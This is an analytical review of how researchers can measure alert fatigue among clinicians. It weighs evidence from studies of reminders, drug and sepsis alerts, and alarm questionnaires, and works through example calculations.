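Researchers can test for alert fatigue by comparing clinicians' responses at different levels of exposure, because fatigue and sound judgment lead to different predictions. If a nurse is fatigued, she would have responded better to the same alerts had she received fewer of them. Records from only one level of exposure can't show whether this is true, even when analysts link the responses to outcomes.

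| What changes | Fatigue predicts | Sound judgment predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More alerts, equally accurate | Clinicians act on a smaller share, including of true alerts | Clinicians act on the same share of true alerts |
| Same number of alerts, less accurate | Little change at first | Clinicians act on fewer alerts, mainly dropping the weakest |
| Fewer alerts, equally accurate | Response to true alerts recovers | No change |
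| Repeats that add nothing new about the patient | Response falls | Response falls |

The first prediction of the judgment explanation assumes that the nurse still has enough time to check her patients when she receives the extra alerts. The last row shows why a weak response to repeated alerts is poor evidence for either explanation.

Learned distrust doesn't fit neatly into either column. Suppose a new nurse expects half of all sepsis alerts to be true, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had already seen ten alerts, five of them true. In fact, 12% are true. After n more alerts, her best estimate will be about:

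Estimated share of true alerts = (5 + 0.12 × n) ÷ (10 + n)

The estimate falls from 50% to 31% after ten alerts, 15% after 100 and 12% after 1,000. If she acts less often as her estimate falls, her response rate will drop quickly and then level off. She is only learning how reliable the alerts are, but an analyst could easily mistake the drop for desensitization. Her distrust becomes a problem if the hospital installs a better model and she keeps treating its alerts like the old ones. The clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* who had stopped relying on alerts could have learned how reliable the current ones were, or could have still been judging them by older, less reliable ones.

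### More reminders and more repeats

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitization separately, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, these 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine or screen for cancer, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders, by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested set of orders.

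The researchers tested for overload by comparing each clinician's acceptance rate with several measures of their work. The table lists the adjusted ratios for reminders.

| Measure for each clinician | Increase | Acceptance ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 1 | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 5 percentage points | 0.90 (0.86–0.95) |
| Average comorbidity count of patients | 1 | 0.49 (0.23–1.03) |
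| Visits per year | 100 | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) |
| Drug alerts per visit | 1 | 1.91 (1.39–2.64) |

A ratio of 0.70 means acceptance was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit. This reduction compounds, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and just under 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

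The number of visits made almost no difference, which counts against workload as the cause. But yearly visits probably reflect whether a clinician works full-time more than how busy they are at a given moment, and the researchers had no data on interruptions or time pressure. The last row is hard to reconcile with a simple overload theory, because clinicians with more drug alerts accepted more reminders. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as having patients who take many drugs, explains this.

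Comparisons between clinicians don't show what happens when one clinician starts to receive more reminders. A low response rate could also cause a high number of reminders, because a reminder may keep returning until someone acts on it. Suppose two clinicians each see 100 unvaccinated patients three times a year, and a vaccine reminder appears at every visit until the patient has had the vaccine. If one clinician acts on half of her reminders and the other on a fifth, the first receives 175 reminders that year and the second receives 244.

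| | Acts on half | Acts on a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders at first visit | 100 | 100 |
| Reminders at second visit | 50 | 80 |
| Reminders at third visit | 25 | 64 |
| Total reminders | 175 | 244 |
| Share that are repeats | 43% | 59% |

If one clinician accepts fewer reminders than another, she gets more reminders per visit and more repeats as a result. Comparing the two would make it seem that more reminders lower acceptance, even though neither clinician is responding to the volume of reminders.

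### Why repeats may deserve an override

Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones because they couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand. The median share of repeats per clinician was 26% for reminders and 32% for drug alerts. Clinicians overrode 88% of later reminders for the same patient if they had overridden the first, and 52% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

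Physicians would show this consistency if they had already made up their minds about a patient, or if they never read the alerts. A physician who decided in March that a patient could safely take two interacting drugs has even more reason to override the same warning in June if the patient has done well on them. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to know whether anything about the patient had changed between the first alert and the repeat.

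A repeated sepsis alert is more likely to contain new information, because the patient's condition can change within hours. If a patient's blood pressure has fallen since the second alert, the third shouldn't count as a repeat in the same sense. An analyst could define a repeat as an alert that fires with no meaningful change in vital signs, laboratory results or risk score since the last one.

Douthit and colleagues found at Duke that repeated alerts can also lower the response rate per firing without any change in clinicians' behavior. A study of exposure should therefore also count responses per patient or per episode.

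### Drug alerts at the floor

The drug alerts in the New York study show another difficulty, called a floor effect. Clinicians accepted so few of them, roughly 0.3%, that acceptance had almost no room to fall. The adjusted ratio for each rise of five percentage points in repeats was 0.84, a slightly stronger association than for reminders, but the confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.03.

At a ratio of 0.84, an acceptance rate of 0.30% would fall to 0.25%. The median clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year, so this amounts to one fewer accepted alert every two years. Clinicians who override nearly every alert could be badly fatigued or correctly rejecting useless alerts, but either way the effect of further exposure would be very hard to detect. A hospital would have the same problem with a sepsis alert that staff almost never open.

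### Whether one alert wears out

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six reminders that launched during the study and stayed in use for at least six months. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed the early peak and decline in acceptance expected from desensitization. Many of these patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season, so clinicians had good reason to accept fewer reminders. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

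This is only modest evidence against desensitization. It covers six reminders and 46 clinicians, many of whom accepted none in a given month. The clinicians were also receiving thousands of other reminders a year. If they were already desensitized to reminders in general, they might have responded weakly to a new one from the first day, leaving little room for a further decline.

In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) tracked 178 physicians randomly assigned to receive alerts about patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, the response rate fell by 2.7% per time period. Health Data Management, a trade publication, reports in *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* that the periods were two weeks long and that the response rate began at about 50%.

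Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as 2.7% per week, but the shorter period doesn't fit the results:

Two-week periods: 50% × 0.973¹⁸ = 31%

One-week periods: 50% × 0.973³⁶ = 19%

The physicians were still responding to 35% of alerts at week 36. That is closer to the first figure, and slightly above it because the decline leveled off.

Referrals fell much further than responses did, from about 33% of alerts to 9%. If every referral followed a response, physicians referred about two thirds of the patients whose alerts they answered at the start, and about a quarter by the end. Desensitization might explain why physicians answered fewer alerts, but it doesn't explain as well why they referred a smaller share of the patients whose alerts they did answer. They may have already referred the most suitable patients, or learned that many of the others were ineligible or unwilling. In that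 case, the later alerts were less useful, and at least part of the decline reflected sound judgment.

When a study randomizes only which physicians receive alerts, exposure increases with time for everyone who receives them. If those physicians respond less over time, they could have become desensitized, or the alerts could have become less useful. A stronger test would start the alerts at different times for different physicians. In week 20, researchers could then compare physicians who had received alerts for 20 weeks with others who had received them for two. Both groups should respond less if the alerts had become less useful, but only the first group should if physicians had become desensitized.

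### One depression alert under a growing load

*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that exposure to other alerts lowers the response to a useful one. The study followed a single alert at UCLA Health from September 2017 to February 2021. The alert appeared, without interrupting the physician, when a patient's answers to the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire, suggested at least mild depression. The study counted physicians as responding if they added a diagnosis, opened a guideline, or clicked a button to record that treatment had begun, that the patient had declined it, or that the patient was already receiving it.

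The alert fired in 55,649 visits with 418 physicians. For each visit, the researchers counted all the non-medication alerts the physician had seen in the previous 90 days.

| Alerts seen in previous 90 days | Adjusted chance of a response | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 125 | 39% | 1 (reference) |
| 125–333 | 42% | 1.12 (1.04–1.21) |
| 334–720 | 32% | 0.71 (0.66–0.77) |
| Over 720 | 20% | 0.38 (0.35–0.42) |

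The alert's trigger stayed the same throughout, so this study comes much closer than the New York study to comparing equally good alerts. The alert's buttons also covered most of the good reasons for not starting treatment, so a missing click is less likely to mean that the physician decided nothing was needed. Physicians saw this alert a median of 72 times in 41 months, or only about twice a month, so the general volume of alerts seems a more likely cause than repetition of this one.

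Differences between physicians don't seem to explain the result either, because the findings barely changed when the researchers compared each physician's visits only with that physician's other visits.

A more serious problem is that the model didn't adjust for the date. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response to the depression alert then declined over many months. Most visits with heavy recent exposure must therefore have come late in the study, so any other gradual change would look like an effect of exposure. For example, physicians might have started recording depression in their notes instead of using the buttons. Murad and colleagues point out that the decline began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and the pandemic shutdown in March 2020, so those two events are unlikely to have started it.

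Physicians still responded more often when patients were sicker. The odds of a response rose by about 5% for each point on the questionnaire, so they were about 47% higher for a patient with a score of 15 than for one with a score of 7 (1.049⁸ = 1.47). Physicians responded less often if the patient already had a diagnosis of depression or a recent antidepressant prescription.

Murad and colleagues estimated a single effect of severity for all levels of exposure. If they had estimated it separately for physicians with light and heavy exposure, they could have tested discrimination as well as the overall response. If heavily exposed physicians mainly stopped responding to mild cases, they were probably setting priorities. If the effect of severity shrank with heavier exposure, physicians were getting worse at picking out the patients who most needed help.

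Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. The adjusted chance of a response was 35% with no competing alerts and 30% with three or more. The effect was clear only among physicians in the middle two groups for recent exposure. Murad and colleagues suggest that the most exposed physicians already responded so rarely that their rate could hardly drop further. That explanation is less convincing here than in the New York drug data, because a response rate of 20% could still fall considerably.

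They recommend that hospitals monitor recent exposure "as a measure of alert fatigue", but exposure is better treated as a possible cause. A hospital that measured fatigue by counting alerts would classify a physician with 800 recent alerts as fatigued even if she had answered every depression alert. The evidence on volume is also mixed. A 2014 study by Bryant and colleagues, cited by Ancker and colleagues, found no correlation between alert volume and override rate.

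The closest comparison for predictive alerts is TREWS, where clinicians were only slightly less likely to evaluate sepsis alerts on time after a day with many alerts on the unit. TREWS sent far fewer alerts than clinicians received at UCLA, so its clinicians may never have reached the level of exposure at which response fell there.

### Falling use during a shift

A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 recorded how physicians' use of an AI tool changed over each shift. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the tool, SHAKED, as a decision-support system built on several large language models. For four weeks, physicians in one of two parallel emergency units could open it for advice. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

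The odds that a physician would open the tool fell by 28% with each hour on shift. If a physician had a 60% chance of opening it at the start, the chance six hours later would be:

Odds = (0.60 ÷ 0.40) × 0.72⁶ = 0.21

Chance = 0.21 ÷ 1.21 = 17%

Yesil attributes this to exhaustion, but the odds ratio is for hours worked, and physicians near the end of a shift may also have had more unfinished tasks or fewer new patients who needed a consultation. They also remained selective, with about three times the odds of using the tool for radiology consultations.

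Physicians have to open SHAKED themselves, so the decline can't be alert fatigue in the usual sense. Still, it is relevant to studies of sepsis alerts. If nurses respond less to these alerts later in a shift, the cause may be the hours they have worked rather than the number of alerts they have received, because the two increase together. An analyst could separate the two effects by comparing nurses at the same hour of their shifts who had received different numbers of alerts.

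### Measuring a decline from a baseline

Ray and colleagues propose a measure that could be used in any of these settings. Researchers would establish a baseline rate of appropriate responses and follow it over time. If the rate showed a statistically significant and sustained fall after they controlled for other influences on response, they would conclude that fatigue was present and judge its severity by the size of the fall.

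Requiring a sustained fall assumes that alerts take time to build up into overload, desensitization or distrust, so the measure would miss fatigue that develops over one night and disappears by the next. Ray and colleagues also want future studies to check whether these falls are associated with the number and relevance of alerts and with the proposed psychological mechanisms.

The denominator matters a great deal. Suppose the nurses on a ward receive 500 sepsis alerts in three months, of which 60 are true. At baseline, they act on 42 of the true alerts and 66 of the false ones. A year later, they leave a random 40% of alerts unread.

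| | Baseline | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on | 42 of 60 (70%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| False alerts acted on | 66 of 440 (15%) | 40 of 440 (9%) |
| Appropriate responses, all alerts | 416 of 500 (83%) | 425 of 500 (85%) |
| d′ | 1.56 | 1.12 |

If every override of a false alert counts as appropriate, the overall rate rises slightly even though the nurses miss 17 more septic patients. The measure works here only if analysts calculate it separately for alerts that deserved action. They should also check false alerts, in case the nurses have simply become more cautious.

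Even the rate for true alerts can mislead, as three other versions of the same ward show.

| Version of the ward | True alerts acted on at baseline | A year later | The measure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the true alerts are subtle | 42 of 60 | 30 of 60 | Fatigue |
| Follow-up takes place in a busier season | 42 of 60 | 30 of 60 | Fatigue |
| Nurses were already fatigued at baseline | 25 of 60 | 25 of 60 | No fatigue |

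In the first version, the nurses always act on 90% of true alerts about obviously ill patients and 40% of those about patients with subtle signs. At baseline, 36 of the 60 true alerts concern obvious cases. The hospital then adjusts the model to warn earlier, and only 12 do:

Baseline: 36 × 0.90 + 24 × 0.40 = 42

Later: 12 × 0.90 + 48 × 0.40 = 30

The nurses still respond to each kind of patient as they did before. To detect this, analysts would need to compare patients who looked equally ill when the alert fired. Keeping the model and its threshold fixed during the study would help, but the mix of patients could still change.

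Ray and colleagues anticipate the seasonal problem. Comparing each winter with the previous one would account for regular seasonal changes, but not for an unusually bad flu year. A comparison ward could help with both. Suppose a second ward has the same sepsis alert and winter rush but far fewer other alerts, and its nurses go from acting on 43 of 60 true alerts to 34 of 60. The response rate has fallen by 20 percentage points on the first ward and 15 on the second, so the extra alerts might explain the five-point difference. With only 60 true alerts in each period, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 24 points either way, so a real study would need many wards.

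The third version is the hardest to fix because nurses who have spent years closing drug warnings may already be tired of alerts when the sepsis model arrives, and no statistical adjustment can recover a baseline that nobody observed. The hospital could instead reduce the other alerts and check whether the response to true sepsis alerts improves. Ray and colleagues also cite a 2017 proposal by Kane-Gill and colleagues to pair inappropriate overrides with separate evidence of high mental workload or desensitization, which might identify fatigue that was present from the start.

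### Varying reliability and number separately

In ordinary hospital data, clinicians who receive more alerts often receive less accurate ones too. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review, found 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Several linked frequent, low-specificity alerts to reduced responsiveness. Because those alerts were numerous and often wrong, clinicians may have responded less out of fatigue, distrust or sound judgment.

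Researchers can separate number from accuracy in a laboratory by assigning participants to four groups.

| | 12% of alerts true | 48% of alerts true |
|---|---|---|
| 25 alerts per session | 3 true, 22 false | 12 true, 13 false |
| 100 alerts per session | 12 true, 88 false | 48 true, 52 false |

If volume causes fatigue, participants in the bottom row should act on a smaller share of true alerts than those above them. If people respond only to accuracy, that share should differ between columns but not between rows. Hospitals that remove false alerts usually move from the bottom left toward the top right. They keep the 12 true alerts and remove 75 false ones, which lowers volume and raises accuracy at the same time, so either change could explain an improvement.

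Experiments that varied only the reliability of alarms have found that people adjust how often they respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave participants another task to do while alarms sounded. About 90% matched their response rate to the proportion of alarms that were true. The rest responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

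Probability matching shows that people notice how reliable an alarm is, but it isn't the best way to use that knowledge. Suppose 12% of sepsis alerts are true and a nurse can't tell which. She should check every patient with an alert if a 12% risk justifies a bedside check, and none otherwise. Matching doesn't indicate fatigue, since participants may start matching early in the experiment, before the alarms could have tired them.

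Researchers who study automation distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In theory, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed events mainly reduce reliance. Ancker and colleagues cite Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) as evidence that frequent false alarms can also worsen overall performance by dividing people's attention. An alert log covers only compliance, so to measure reliance on a sepsis model, a hospital would have to record how often nurses check patients without an alert.

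In clinical simulations, researchers write the cases, so they know which alerts deserve action and can calculate discrimination without waiting for a diagnosis that depends on the clinician's own orders. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2010) asked clinicians to handle drug-safety alerts in a simulated prescribing system under time pressure. According to Ancker and colleagues, the participants mishandled eight of 211 alerts through automatic actions taken without conscious attention, which suggested fatigue. Ancker and colleagues give this as 13%, but eight of 211 is just under 4%, so the 13% may be a share of the mishandled alerts only.

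The finding is useful because it separates automatic errors from errors of knowledge, which chart reviewers can rarely do. It doesn't show that earlier alerts caused the automatic errors, because time pressure could also have caused them. A simulation of sepsis alerts could test this by giving every participant the same 20 true alerts, mixed with different numbers of false ones. But an hour in a simulator can't reproduce months of exposure, and clinicians who know researchers are watching may read alerts they would normally close.

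Two other studies that Ancker and colleagues describe are closer to everyday practice. In a chart review of warfarin interaction alerts by Miller and colleagues (2011), the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts delivered at the same time. Because the overrides were inappropriate, this finding fits fatigue better than clinical judgment. In a randomized trial, Baseman and colleagues (2013) sent public health messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week was associated with 41% lower odds of recalling a message's content, which would reduce a 50% chance of recall to 37%. However, the researchers measured memory, and clinicians can act properly on a message and then forget it.

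### Taking alerts away

If too many alerts cause fatigue, removing some should improve the response to those that remain. The hospital studied by Schreiber and colleagues, which hid interaction alerts for 18 pairs of drugs, cut these alerts by 10.3% but still had an override rate of 96.7%. This looks like evidence against fatigue until one works out how much the rate could have changed:

New override rate = (old rate − share removed × override rate of removed alerts) ÷ (1 − share removed)

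This formula assumes that physicians treat the remaining alerts as before. Even if they had overridden every alert that the hospital later hid, the rate would have fallen only to (0.967 − 0.103) ÷ 0.897, or 96.3%. A real change in behavior would also have been hard to see. If physicians had accepted the remaining alerts a third more often, the override rate would still have been about 95.6%.

The result shows that a small cut in alerts didn't lead to a large change in how often physicians accepted them. It doesn't rule out fatigue, because physicians still received nine out of every ten alerts. It also doesn't show that they were wrong to override the remaining alerts, since overriding most of them may have been appropriate.

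The override rate can also fall without any change in how clinicians respond to the remaining alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. Removing half of all alerts would produce the same fall if pharmacists had always overridden the removed alerts and kept responding to the rest as before. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only responses to alerts that were present both before and after the change.

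AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* describes a randomized trial in nine intensive care units, which gave patients 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the system showed alerts only for interactions considered high risk. This is better evidence than click counts that removing weak alerts can improve care, because changing the mix of alerts can't by itself alter which drugs patients receive. Physicians may have been less fatigued and paid more attention to each alert. They may also have recognized that the remaining alerts were worth reading, which is sound judgment rather than a change in fatigue. The hospital benefits in both cases, but the trial can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

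A hospital could separate these explanations more cleanly by varying the threshold of a sepsis alert. It could randomly assign wards to receive alerts at a predicted risk of either 5% or 10%, with the score shown on every alert. Researchers would then compare responses only to alerts above 10%, which fire on both groups of wards. If the extra alerts cause fatigue, nurses on the 5% wards should respond less well to these shared alerts, whereas nurses who judge each alert by its score should respond equally well on both groups of wards. If the hospital hid the scores, nurses on the 5% wards would have good reason to trust every alert less, and researchers could no longer distinguish distrust from fatigue.

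On the 5% wards, some patients would have set off an alert before their risk passed 10%, and a nurse might have examined them by then. The fairest comparison would therefore use patients whose risk jumped from below 5% to above 10% between consecutive scores, so that both groups of nurses were seeing their first alert about the patient.

The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of true alerts acted on, each group would need:

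n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 353 true alerts

At a PPV of 20%, a study would need about 1,765 eligible alerts in each group. It would need more than that in practice because nurses on the same ward tend to respond alike, so each extra alert from a ward adds less information.

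## Asking and observing clinicians

Researchers interview clinicians, give them questionnaires and watch them work to find out how they handle alerts. An alert log can record that a nurse closed a sepsis alert, but not whether she read it, understood it or weighed it against what she knew about the patient. Experiments that vary exposure to alerts can show that clinicians respond less well without showing which of these steps failed.

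One clinician interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* gave two reasons for pressing the same button. After following a patient for a couple of days and settling on a treatment plan, the clinician would answer that they did not suspect sepsis. They had also pressed the button many times "just to get it off the screen because I'm trying to do something else". A log would record both responses as dismissals, although only the first reflects a judgment about the patient.

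### What clinicians say about their own fatigue

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia and groups their accounts by what went wrong. Sometimes the doctors didn't notice the alert, sometimes they recognized it from its title or layout and closed it without reading further, and sometimes they read it properly and found it slow or difficult to interpret.

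Only the last of these consistently felt like fatigue. Many of the doctors considered their shortcuts efficient, although one said that allergy and interaction warnings often look the same, so a doctor who goes by appearance could mistake one for the other. If a hospital asked its doctors how tired they were of alerts, the highest scores might therefore come from those who still read them.

The doctor who reported no fatigue, because the hospital's alerts were not worth relying on, also described putting off alerts. When opening a chart for a specific purpose, the doctor did not treat a prompt to update the resuscitation plan as a priority. The doctor also complained of needing six clicks to find one answer, and wanted an alert for when all of a patient's blood results were back. These comments sound more like a judgment of the current alerts than fatigue from them. We can't tell from the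 interview whether the doctor would notice a useful alert among the others.

The interviews also revealed influences that aren't recorded in alert logs. Pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages competed with the alerts. An alert sent to a whole team could seem like nobody's job in particular. New doctors watched colleagues click through alerts and learned to see them as a nuisance. A doctor who learns this in the first week may ignore a new alert from the day it launches.

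These accounts depend on memory, so they leave out alerts the doctors never noticed. The doctors volunteered through emails, posters and personal contacts, so those with strong opinions about alerts may have been more likely to take part. The researchers had no log data to compare with what the doctors said. As far as the researchers knew, none of the doctors used AI-based alerts.

The interviews in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* are closer to the subject because all 20 physicians and nurses used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system. They described it as a "second pair of eyes" and said they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with it. All of them preferred it to the hospital's older rule-based alert. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test after the clinician had indicated that the patient didn't have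 sepsis.

General weariness with alerts would not explain why the same clinicians disliked one sepsis alert and welcomed another. The developers had also designed TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so clinicians could check the patient and see what had triggered the alert. Clinicians might trust a model much less if it warned earlier.

Several clinicians had the opposite worry, that colleagues would let the system decide and stop assessing patients. One had seen this happen with automated tools. Such reliance would lower the override rate while making clinicians' judgment worse.

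Clinicians may also describe their behavior inaccurately. At the five TREWS hospitals, clinicians dismissed 29% of the alerts they evaluated about patients with sepsis, and we can't tell from the interviews how many of those dismissals followed the careful process they described. Two of the researchers, Henry and Saria, stand to gain financially from TREWS, and some participants may have softened their criticism if they knew this.

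### Measuring workload with NASA-TLX

Questionnaires reach more people than interviews and produce scores that researchers can compare. The best-known workload scale is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. They based it on ratings from 16 experiments, with tasks ranging from simple mental exercises to flight simulation. People rate a task on six dimensions, each from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of dimensions, they choose the one that contributed more to their workload. A dimension's weight is the number of times they choose it.

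The ratings and weights below are for an invented nurse after a night shift.

| Dimension | What she rates | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and deciding the work took | 80 | 4 |
| Physical demand | How physically tiring it was | 40 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed she felt | 90 | 5 |
| Performance | How far she fell short of her goals | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work | 70 | 3 |
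| Frustration | How stressed or irritated she felt | 60 | 1 |

Weighted score = (80 × 4 + 40 × 0 + 90 × 5 + 30 × 2 + 70 × 3 + 60 × 1) ÷ 15 = 73

Many researchers take the unweighted average, which here is 62. Others leave out some dimensions. *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load* used only mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand and effort in a survey of 848 US physicians, whose scores averaged 262.5 out of 400. That version omits frustration, probably the dimension closest to what clinicians mean by alert fatigue.

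NASA-TLX can be used for almost any task, including responding to predictive alerts. But a score for a whole shift can't show how much of the workload came from alerts. The nurse above might have scored 73 because two patients deteriorated at once, even if she received no alerts.

### Questionnaires about alarm fatigue

The Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire, named after the Berlin hospital where it was developed, asks directly about alarms. *A brief questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue in nurses and physicians* (Wunderlich, Amende-Wolf and colleagues, 2023) describes its development. The researchers started with 124 possible questions, mostly from earlier studies. They removed duplicates, tested the wording on 15 nurses and physicians, and asked 32 experts whether each question suited the purpose. They then sent the remaining 27 questions to staff in 15 intensive care units and analyzed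 585 responses. They used factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, to help reduce the list to nine questions on two scales.

| Alarm stress | Alarm coping (scored in reverse) |
|---|---|
| Too many alarms lower my performance and motivation | The ward regularly updates and shares its alarm procedures |
| Too many alarms cause me physical symptoms, such as headaches | Staff respond quickly and appropriately |
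| Alarms reduce my concentration | I can tell which patient, device and situation an alarm is for |
| Alarms often interrupt my work | Staff regularly adjust alarm limits to suit the patient |
| Alarms sometimes confuse me | |

Wunderlich, Krampe and colleagues then tested the two scales on new groups of 265 and 1,212 intensive care staff in Germany (*Evaluating the Construct Validity of the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire*, 2024). Most measures of fit supported the division into two scales. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the questions on a scale, was 0.72 and 0.77 for alarm stress. For alarm coping it was 0.49 and 0.55, well below the 0.7 that researchers usually want.

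Wunderlich and colleagues had no established measure of alarm fatigue to compare with their questionnaire scores, so they asked participants to rate their own fatigue from 0% to 100%. The correlations were moderate, at 0.45 and 0.53. They acknowledge that people probably can't rate their own alarm fatigue accurately, which is why they wanted a questionnaire. They did not check whether staff with high scores missed more alarms or answered them more slowly.

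The questionnaire may also miss desensitization. The researchers include it in their definition of alarm fatigue and initially expected it to form a separate group of questions, but the final version has no such scale. A nurse who has stopped noticing alarms could honestly say that they don't interrupt her work or reduce her concentration, and so get a low score for alarm stress. Most of the coping questions are about how the ward manages alarms rather than how the nurse responds to them.

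An older questionnaire for nurses, published by Torabizadeh and colleagues in 2017, has 13 questions. One is whether they turn off the alarms at the start of every shift, which concerns behavior rather than a state of mind. *Alarm fatigue and moral distress in ICU nurses in COVID-19 pandemic* reports an alpha of 0.91 for the questionnaire and a possible score range of 8 to 44, but the full range is 0 to 52. Because two questions are scored in reverse, 8 and 44 are the scores of someone who gives the same extreme answer to every question.

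Scores from the Charité questionnaire also need careful interpretation. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* describes the nurses' average score, 49% of the maximum, as moderate to high fatigue, although it is almost exactly the middle of the scale.

Nobody appears to have validated any of these questionnaires for predictive alerts. Both alarm questionnaires are about device alarms, and questions about adjusting alarm limits make little sense for a sepsis model whose threshold the nurse can't change. A hospital could rewrite the questions, but it would have to test the new version, preferably against how staff respond to true alerts.

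### The Kane-Gill proposal

Kane-Gill, O'Connor and colleagues (2017), in *Technologic Distractions (Part 1)*, proposed measuring both clinicians' behavior and their mental state. In their own review of 26 articles, they had to use the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. According to Ray and colleagues, Kane-Gill's group suggested that future studies measure the rate of inappropriate overrides per alert and count it as alert fatigue only if it occurs together with high cognitive load or desensitization. Researchers would measure the mental state separately, for example with an existing workload scale.

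| Clinician | Cognitive load or desensitization | Inappropriate overrides | Alert fatigue under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired but judges well | High | Few | No |
| Rested but often wrong | Low | Many | No |
| Tired and often wrong | High | Many | Yes |

The proposal handles the first two clinicians sensibly. A nurse at the end of a hard night may have a very high workload score and still act on 27 of 30 true sepsis alerts. She may need a break, but she still responds to alerts. A rested physician may dismiss true alerts because he doesn't realize that an older patient can have sepsis without a fever. He needs training, and fewer alerts wouldn't help him.

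The third clinician is harder to classify, because a high workload and frequent overrides of true alerts can occur together without one causing the other. Suppose 30 of 100 nurses have a high workload, and 20 override many true alerts because they know too little about sepsis. If these problems are unrelated, about six nurses will have both, and the proposal will count all six as fatigued.

Researchers could survey the same nurse after several shifts and see whether she overrides more true alerts when her workload is high. Comparing her with herself helps because her knowledge of sepsis is unlikely to change much from one night to the next. Researchers would also need to compare shifts with similar patients but different numbers of alerts, since the extra workload might come from the patients rather than the alerts.

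A workload scale could also miss the most desensitized clinicians. Closing alerts unread takes very little effort, and *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* suggests that clinicians may do it to protect themselves from overload. A nurse who has learned to do this might report a low workload while overriding nearly every true alert. Under the proposal, she would count as fatigued only if researchers measured her desensitization in some other way. Researchers usually infer desensitization from a weaker response to repeated alerts, but that is also a measure of behavior, so it wouldn't be independent of her overrides.

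With predictive alerts, the rate of inappropriate overrides also depends on the model's PPV. If only overrides of true alerts count as inappropriate, the rate per alert cannot exceed the PPV. A nurse who ignores every alert would have 12 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts at a hospital where the PPV is 12%, but only four at a hospital where it is 4%. The hospital with the worse model would seem to have less fatigue. Dividing by the number of true alerts avoids this problem and gives a rate of 100% at both hospitals.

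### Perceived burden and burnout

The number of alerts clinicians receive does not always match how burdened they feel. Gregory, Russo and Singh (2017), in *Electronic Health Record Alert-Related Workload as a Predictor of Burnout*, surveyed 16 primary care clinicians at a Veterans Affairs hospital about inbox notifications, such as test results and refill requests. Clinicians who felt more burdened by them reported more physical fatigue and cognitive weariness, two of the three parts of the burnout scale. The hours they spent on notifications did not significantly predict any of the three parts.

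The study is too weak to show that perceived burden matters and actual burden does not, though people sometimes summarize it that way. The "objective" hours were the clinicians' own estimates. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect of time spent. Clinicians also rated their burden and burnout on the same questionnaire, and someone who is already burned out may find every part of the job more burdensome.

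*Changes in Electronic Notification Volume and Primary Care Provider Burnout* (2023), a much larger study, used measured notification counts from 138 Veterans Health Administration facilities before and after a program to reduce low-value notifications. The daily average fell from 128 to 114 per clinician, although some facilities had large increases. Neither increases nor decreases were associated with changes in burnout. In the seven facilities where notifications rose by more than 30%, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 61% to 46%, probably for other reasons, since burnout fell elsewhere too. Around 40% of the health system's staff did not answer the surveys, and the most burned-out clinicians may have been among them.

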